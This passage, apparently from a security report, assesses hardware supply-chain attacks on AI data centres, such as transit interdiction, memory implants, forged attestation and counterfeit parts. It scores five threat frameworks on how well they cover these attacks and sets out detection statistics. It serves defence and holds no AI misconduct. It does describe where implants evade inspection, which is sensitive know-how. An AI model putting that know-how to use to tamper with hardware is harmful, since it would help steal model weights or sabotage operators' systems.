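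This position is consistent, and reasonable for a data centre that controls who touches its machines. But customers choose confidential computing because they do not want to trust whoever runs the machine. Interdiction causes a similar problem for a company that owns its data centre, since guards there cannot protect a server before it arrives. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to develop Battering RAM, lists maintenance staff and the kind of surveillance that Snowden revealed as possible ways to get the necessary access.

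An interceptor would still face obstacles that the researchers did not. TEE.fail needs control of the operating system, which the buyer normally installs after delivery, so the interceptor would need another way in, such as altered firmware. The device also has to stay in the server. An inspector who opens the case and removes the memory modules should therefore have a good chance of seeing it, even though attestation misses it and KU Leuven says that its attack leaves no trace. Software that reads the memory's serial numbers probably would not find the device, because the genuine memory is still present and still reports its serial numbers.

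Intel says that an integrity feature on its newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail is harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They suggest checking that a server is in a secure place, or giving secrets only to particular processors known to be in one. Either measure should stop an attacker from using a stolen key on a machine elsewhere, but would not help if someone had altered the approved machine before it reached the secure place.

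Companies sometimes release protections against attacks they consider out of scope. AMD considered another physical attack out of scope, but its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists protections AMD released in December 2025. Tom's Hardware also reports a 2026 attack that forges AMD's attestation reports without physical access.

### One altered board in 10,000

Even a check that usually works can be difficult to use when altered boards are very rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 boards, exactly one of which is altered, and staff test them all. This example uses the detection and false-alarm rates from the power-measurement experiment. That is a generous assumption, because the experiment tested altered firmware on a single device, and nobody knows whether the rates would hold for altered boards.

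At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flags about 100 of the 9,999 good boards and has a 93.2% chance of flagging the altered one. The chance that a flagged board is altered is therefore about 0.932 ÷ (0.932 + 99.99), or 0.9%.

| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Good boards flagged | Chance that a flagged board is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.2% | 1% | About 100 | 1 in 108 |
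| 97.1% | 5% | About 500 | 1 in 516 |
| 53% (subtle tampering) | 1% | About 100 | 1 in 190 |
| 70% (subtle tampering) | 5% | About 500 | 1 in 715 |

Accepting more false alarms makes the test more likely to catch the altered board, but makes each alarm weaker evidence of tampering. In all four cases, more than 99% of alarms are false, so a company cannot reasonably accuse a supplier based on one alarm. The company would also get about as many alarms if nobody had altered any boards.

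The test is still worth running. If a thorough inspection takes two hours, inspecting every board would take 20,000 hours, while inspecting only the roughly 100 flagged at the 1% rate would take about 200. Passing the test also lowers the chance that a board is altered from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 146,000 at the rates in the table's top row, though only to about 1 in 21,000 for subtle tampering.

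The inspection that follows must be able to detect the altered board. Suppose it detects 90% of altered boards, wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and makes its errors independently of the power test. On average, one good board would then fail both checks, and the altered board would have an 84% chance of failing both. A board that fails both checks therefore has about a 46% chance of being altered, which is a good reason to send it to a specialist laboratory.

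The assumption most likely to fail is that the two checks are independent. If staff repeat the power test, a harmless board with an unusual component will probably fail again for the same reason. If they only inspect the flagged boards by eye, they may clear the altered one because the change is inside a chip. The second check should detect the kind of change that caused the first alarm without flagging the same harmless differences.

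## Which framework covers AI hardware interdiction and implants best?

A specialist laboratory can take apart only a few suspicious boards, so a security team must decide in advance which attacks to prepare for and where to look. CAPEC describes the attacks best, and SP 800-161 has the most useful safeguards against them. ATT&CK is more up to date than either, and a kill chain is still a good guide once an implant starts to communicate.

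### Six tests and five cases

A framework can have a heading for an attack and still be little help against it. Six questions show how far its coverage goes:

1. Does it name the attack, or only a broader group of attacks?
2. Does it place the attack in the life of the equipment, so that tampering in a factory is separate from tampering on a lorry?
3. Does it describe the attack closely enough for someone to recognise it?
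4. Does it attach a control?
5. Does it distinguish classes of attacker, such as counterfeiters and state agencies?
6. Is it up to date?

Five cases cover most of a server's life after chip fabrication:

- Someone alters an accelerator server after it leaves the integrator (the company that assembles it) and before it reaches the data centre.
- A company buys a counterfeit network part as a replacement.
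- Someone alters the firmware of a management controller at a supplier.
- A technician fits a device inside an installed server.
- Drives or accelerators leave the building for repair or disposal.

None of the cases concerns the design of a chip. Adding one would probably help CAPEC, which has seven patterns for the design phase.

### Which attacks do the frameworks name?

The table scores the first two tests because their results vary most from case to case. A framework gets one point for naming the attack and one for placing it. The scores are this report's judgement. Several System of Trust factors often apply to the same case, so most cells in that column give a group of factors instead of a number.

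| Case | Cyber Kill Chain | ATT&CK | CAPEC | SP 800-161 | System of Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server altered in transit | Steps 3 and 5: **0** | T1195, T1195.003: **2** | 522: **2** | PE-16, SR-9, SR-10, SC-30: **1** | RF-96; transport and packaging factors: **1** |
| Counterfeit network part bought as a replacement | No step: **0** | T1195: **1** | 530, 535: **2** | SR-11, MA-6: **2** | Counterfeit factors: **1** |
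| Management-controller firmware altered at a supplier | Step 2: **0** | T1195.003: **1** | 532, 537, 677: **2** | SA-10, SI-7: **1** | Malicious-taint factors for manufacturing: **1** |
| Device fitted by a technician | Step 5: **0** | T1200: **2** | 401, 440: **2** | MA-5, SR-10: **1** | Malicious-taint factors for maintenance: **1** |
| Storage or accelerators leaving for repair or disposal | Step 7: **0** | No direct entry: **0** | 675: **1** | PE-16, SR-12: **2** | Service security category: **0** |
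| Total out of 10 | **0** | **6** | **9** | **7** | **4** |

The kill chain's score of zero is harsh, because its steps describe what an intruder does, whatever the equipment, and it had little chance of passing two tests about equipment. The step numbers show where each attack would fall if an analyst forced it into the model. A counterfeiter who only wants money doesn't fit any step, because there is no intrusion.

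ATT&CK earns two points for the server altered in transit only because the parent entry (T1195) lists shipment interdiction. The hardware entry below it (T1195.003) treats all tampering before delivery as one technique, so a stricter scorer would deduct a point. ATT&CK covers the technician scenario better. RAND describes USB cables, sold for $180, that conceal a chip for controlling a computer remotely, and these are a clear example of T1200. A device between the processor and its memory fits T1200 less clearly, though the entry mentions reading memory.

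The firmware cell is the most doubtful for CAPEC, because none of the three patterns mentions a management controller. In Altered Installed BIOS (CAPEC-532), the attacker sends altered start-up firmware to the victim or one of its suppliers. In Infiltration of Hardware Development Environment (CAPEC-537), the attacker gets malicious software into the environment where engineers develop hardware or firmware. CAPEC-677 covers malware in a motherboard's flash memory, where a management controller often keeps its firmware. MITRE lists CAPEC-677 only under sustainment but the other two under both sustainment and production, so CAPEC covers the supplier's stage.

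CAPEC loses a point in the last row because CAPEC-675 covers decommissioned devices but not faulty accelerators returned to the manufacturer under warranty, although these may have handled the same weights.

SP 800-161 has more controls for goods in transit than the other frameworks. It scores only one point for transit because it mentions someone diverting a component and substituting a counterfeit, but has no scenario in which someone adds an implant. The System of Trust names interception in RF-96, but only for chips and only under manufacturing. It scores zero for equipment that leaves the building. MITRE defines service security as "risks related to the security of a service delivered", which is broad enough to include a recycler but does not mention one.

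CAPEC and SP 800-161 would tie at 8 points if the scoring were changed slightly to require CAPEC to name the management controller and to count SP 800-161's remark about diverted components as naming interdiction. Their order is therefore not secure, but both are well ahead of the System of Trust.

### Recognition, controls, attackers and age

On the third test, CAPEC-522 best describes how hardware is swapped in transit, the System of Trust best covers signs of counterfeits, and ATT&CK best covers signs that a machine can record itself. All five offer little help to an inspector who wants to know what an implant on a server board looks like. Comparing the board with others from the same order would work better.

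SP 800-161 clearly covers controls best. ATT&CK has one mitigation for altered hardware, and the two CAPEC patterns for the technician's device have none. The System of Trust helps a buyer find out whether a supplier has safeguards, but it doesn't offer a remedy if they are missing.

None of the five has anything like RAND's five classes of attacker. SP 800-161 comes closest, because its risk form begins with a threat source. A company can fill in the form once for a counterfeiter and again for a state agency, and reach different decisions about the same part. CAPEC records the skill and resources that an attack needs, so a reader can guess who might attempt it.

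Those guesses will often be wrong about states. RAND warns that estimates of an attack's cost can mislead, because a state builds a capability once and then reuses it. For example, if an agency spends $20 million on a workshop and uses it on 100 shipments, the workshop adds $200,000 to the cost of each interdiction. A company that estimated the cost of interdiction at $20 million might wrongly conclude that nobody would do it for a few servers.

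ATT&CK is the most current of the five frameworks, while CAPEC and the Cyber Kill Chain have gone longest without a revision. A framework's age matters most for firmware, where both the attacks and the checks keep changing.

### RAND's attack vectors

RAND's list is a useful check on the frameworks because RAND set criteria for including an attack vector. It required evidence of real use, testimony from several experts that such evidence existed in secret, or agreement among most of the experts who commented that the attack was new but likely. A match with the list therefore suggests that a catalogue entry describes an attack that has been used or that experts consider likely.

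| RAND's attack vector | Nearest entries | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive systems | CAPEC-390 and 401; T1200 | Good |
| Placement of portable devices | T1200; kill-chain step 3 | Good |
| Access to devices in other locations | CAPEC-507 | Theft only |
| Evasion of access control systems | CAPEC-390 | Good |
| Penetration of hardware security | CAPEC-624; SR-9; tamper-tolerance factors | Good |
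| Armed break-in | None | None |
| Military takeover | None | None |
| Services and equipment | T1195; CAPEC-439 and 522; SR-9, SR-10 and SR-11; RF-96 | Good |
| Code and infrastructure | T1195; CAPEC-446 and 538 | Good |
| Vendors with access to information | System of Trust: organisational security and service security | Partial |
| Machine-learning supply chain | CAPEC-539; RF-96 | Hardware only |

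The kill chain covers portable devices well because Hutchins and colleagues considered USB sticks as a delivery route. CAPEC's fault injection pattern (CAPEC-624) covers several of RAND's examples of ways to defeat protected hardware, including sudden changes to a chip's clock or voltage and lasers fired at its transistors.

Armed break-ins and military takeovers seem to have no entry, control or factor of their own in any of the five frameworks. RAND reports that on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country. The gap is understandable, since purchasing managers can do little to stop soldiers, but it would be a mistake to treat these frameworks as a complete list of physical threats.

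CAPEC only partly covers access to devices elsewhere. It has a pattern for stolen equipment, but that pattern does not cover copying a laptop's contents in a hotel room and leaving the laptop there. RAND cites reports that the contents of a US commerce secretary's laptop were believed to have been copied this way during a trip to China in 2007.

Conversely, the frameworks separate attacks that RAND groups together. CAPEC has different patterns for a server altered in transit, a counterfeit spare and a compromised motherboard, while RAND puts all three under its vector for services and equipment. A company that uses RAND's levels to set its goals could use CAPEC's patterns to divide up that vector.

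### What published comparisons found

Other researchers have compared some of these frameworks, though for different purposes. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on ATT&CK, says that CAPEC focuses mainly on applications and ATT&CK mainly on network infrastructure. It reports several projects that combined the two to cover a wider range of threats. It also mentions Straub's comparison of ATT&CK, the Cyber Kill Chain and STRIDE, a scheme for classifying threats to software.

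The survey's description of CAPEC is fair for the whole catalogue, but it would mislead someone looking for help with hardware, because CAPEC's supply-chain patterns cover hardware at least as well as software.

*Contrasting global approaches for identifying and managing cybersecurity risks in supply chains* (2022) compares guidance from several countries with a taxonomy of supply-chain attacks from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It concludes that SP 800-161 "aligns closely with the taxonomy" and could help countries agree on common principles. This partly supports the high score for SP 800-161, but the paper identifies the software supply chain as a critical new frontier. A guide could match the taxonomy well because of its advice on software and still say little about protecting hardware in transit and storage.

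The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* is more critical of existing data-centre standards. It lists hardware, firmware and the supply chain as one gap in them, and the management plane, which includes management controllers, as another. That agrees with the table's weak results for controller firmware. Even CAPEC's full score there depends on patterns that don't mention a controller.

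Thiergart and colleagues list the current edition of SP 800-161 among the references for their SL5 standard. People who write requirements for AI data centres evidently find it relevant, though a citation isn't evidence that the controls in SP 800-161 work.

### Do they cover these attacks only in name?

The main advantage of the purpose-built frameworks (CAPEC, SP 800-161 and the System of Trust) is that they can help a buyer before an implant has done any harm. At that stage, the buyer can still choose another freight company, ask for seals, inspect a server or refuse a spare part, but a kill chain offers almost no help. The purpose-built frameworks also cover sabotage and counterfeits, which may never produce suspicious network traffic.

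A sceptic could answer that much of this coverage exists in name only. The System of Trust has no questions about tampering during maintenance, several CAPEC patterns have no mitigations, and NIST's control on deliveries is very short. A company could cite all three in its security plan and still accept an altered server, and the plan might make its managers less careful. A kill chain at least directs the team to a place where many implants must become detectable, even if nobody knows how they got in.

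The maintenance factors and several of CAPEC's hardware patterns are too vague to act on, but CAPEC-522 and SP 800-161 give usable guidance. Their measures include vetted couriers, varied routes, central depots and inspections on arrival. These may fail against a state agency, but they are specific enough for a manager to put into practice within a month.

Detection through network traffic also has weaknesses. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. One of its experts said that highly classified networks tested internally for leaks had about 300 unintended communications a year, though such networks should not communicate with the outside at all. Investigating each one might reveal an implant, but a team used to them might dismiss the implant's signal as another accident.

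Both sides of this argument start from a list of attacks. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) propose starting from losses instead, and apply this approach to an AI data centre facing a state attacker. The operator decides which losses it can't accept, then works out what must always be true of its technology and staff to prevent them. A rule that components that have handled model weights may not leave the building intact would apply to a failed board, a drive under warranty and a hidden memory chip, whether or not any catalogue lists them.

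A company can start with NIST's criticality analysis, which begins with the organisation's most important activities. A catalogue of attacks is still useful afterwards, because staff who try to imagine every way of breaking a rule will forget some.

### One altered server, five frameworks

Supporters of all five frameworks can reply that the frameworks complement each other and do different jobs, so it makes little sense to ask which is best. A fair way to test this is to follow one altered server through all five. In this example, an AI company orders 200 accelerator servers, and a foreign agency fits an implant to one of them in a warehouse.

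1. **System of Trust, before the order.** Purchasing staff assess the integrator. The only ready-made question about transport is whether it uses software to manage shipments, so they add one about who holds the servers each night. They learn that the freight company will leave them in a shared warehouse for two nights.
2. **SP 800-161, in the contract.** A manager asks for a locked store and numbered seals (PE-16 and SR-9) and a record of everyone who holds each server (SR-4). She also names the engineer who will inspect them on arrival (SR-10).
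3. **CAPEC, before shipment.** The security team reads CAPEC-522 and notices that an attacker has to learn the route and practise on a similar system. The team limits the number of people who know the route and picks the components most worth swapping, so that the engineer can concentrate on those.
4. **ATT&CK, after installation.** The agency has copied the seals. The engineer has time to open 20 of the 200 servers, which gives a 10% chance of including the altered one, and he misses it. Software then checks every server for the signs in T1195.003, but this implant leaves the firmware and the inventory unchanged.
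5. **Kill chain, six months later.** A management controller tries to reach an unknown address. The network team recognises command and control, blocks it and works backwards. The custody record shows that the server spent two nights in the warehouse beside 11 others, and the team opens those as well.

The reply is fairly convincing. The kill chain helped the team act on the discovery, but without the custody record the investigation would have stopped at a server with an unexplained chip. With only the record, nobody would have known that anything was wrong.

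The example is also an easy test for the frameworks, because the implant communicates over a network that the company monitors. If the implant had only stored data, the controls on disposal and removal (SR-12 and PE-16) would have been the last defence.

Moving between the frameworks is difficult because the published links can leave out relevant controls. An analyst who followed them from CAPEC-522 through ATT&CK to NIST's controls would miss every control that the manager used. For software, *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) maps ATT&CK's techniques to 73 supply-chain security tasks, drawn from frameworks including SP 800-161. A similar mapping for hardware would make the combined approach much more practical.

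A small team may not have time for five frameworks. It could sensibly start with SP 800-161's controls on delivery and inspection, and with CAPEC-522, which takes a few minutes to read. The System of Trust can wait until the company has a real choice of suppliers, which it may never have for accelerators.

### What is different about AI hardware

All five frameworks are meant for organisations in general. Four features of the AI industry change how well their advice works.

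In NIST's scenario about an untrustworthy chip plant, changing supplier gave by far the most protection for the money, but AI companies have few suppliers to choose from. Nvidia sells most AI accelerators, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the leading designs for Nvidia, AMD and Google. An AI company that moved from Nvidia to AMD would still depend on the same manufacturer, and its engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. A supplier with more orders than it can fill also has little reason to accept an inspection clause from any but its largest customers.

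A few suppliers dominate the top of the AI supply chain, but the rest of it is still complex. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes AI supply chains as globally distributed and increasingly opaque. A buyer may have no choice of accelerator but a wide choice of integrators, freight companies and repair firms. A System of Trust assessment is most worthwhile for these companies, because the buyer can act on the result.

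Some AI companies are gaining more control by designing their own chips, as Google has long done with its TPUs. Guo and Tomlinson report that this is increasingly common among model developers and companies that run models. A company with its own design files could have a laboratory compare a finished chip with them, which an Nvidia customer cannot do without Nvidia's help. But designing chips also brings new risks. In CAPEC-671, an attacker alters the requirements for a custom chip before it is designed, and in CAPEC-539, an attacker adds a malicious function during development. For most buyers these attacks are the supplier's problem, but for a company that designs its own accelerators they concern its own staff and contractors.

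Identical boards in a large cluster are easier to compare with each other, but they also share weaknesses. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of management controllers and similar systems can spread across a cluster. Guo and Tomlinson note that the failure of a single server can halt a training run that takes several weeks, so a saboteur seeking delay might need to alter very little.

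Dividing a model among accelerators gives some protection against theft. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so an implant that reads one accelerator's memory could capture at most 8% of the weights at a time, although it could collect more if the operator moved work between machines. An implant in a network card or main processor through which the whole model passes could capture much more. None of the five frameworks has advice on this, so a company that follows SP 800-161 has to include it in its own criticality analysis, where a $2,000 network card might well rank above a far more expensive accelerator.

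Many AI developers rent some or all of their computing from cloud companies. The developer owns the weights, but the cloud company orders the servers, signs for the delivery and sends technicians to repair them. CAPEC's advice on packaging is then useful only to the cloud company. The developer also may not have access to the management controllers that ATT&CK's checks depend on.

Tenants rely mainly on contracts, so SP 800-161 is more valuable here than its score suggests. A tenant can require the cloud company to inspect equipment, keep custody records and destroy failed boards, and to pass these duties on to its own suppliers. It can also assess the cloud company as a service in the System of Trust, though neither approach is as good as being on site. A tenant could rely on attestation instead, but someone with physical access to a server may be able to forge it.

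The frameworks mostly assume that an organisation can manage its risks with its own staff and contracts. That assumption is weaker when model weights are valuable enough to attract states, because a company can't stop a government from opening a crate at customs. A company that follows every control in SP 800-161 could still be outmatched by an agency that prepares for years to reach one shipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some measures at the top two levels of their scale for protecting AI know-how may need a government's help.

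Companies may do better against powerful suppliers and states if they act together. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including people from AI laboratories, chip providers and data-centre operators, are developing a roadmap and standard for SL5 that includes supply-chain security. A chip maker that would ignore one customer's inspection clause might accept a standard it helped write, but it might also use its role in the drafting to keep the standard easy to meet.

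Governments could fill some of the gaps. IAPS has asked for a NIST standard on the security of AI data centres, and for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to appoint programme managers for AI hardware security and for physical supply-chain security. NIST has started with Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, the staff and the supply chain to a related project.

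Another approach is to simplify the hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run trained models. Their hardware would have as few features as possible, and designers would use mathematical methods to verify the most sensitive components. A simpler board has fewer places to hide an implant and takes less time to inspect. But the facilities would have limited connectivity, restricted physical access and software that operators can't freely change, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.
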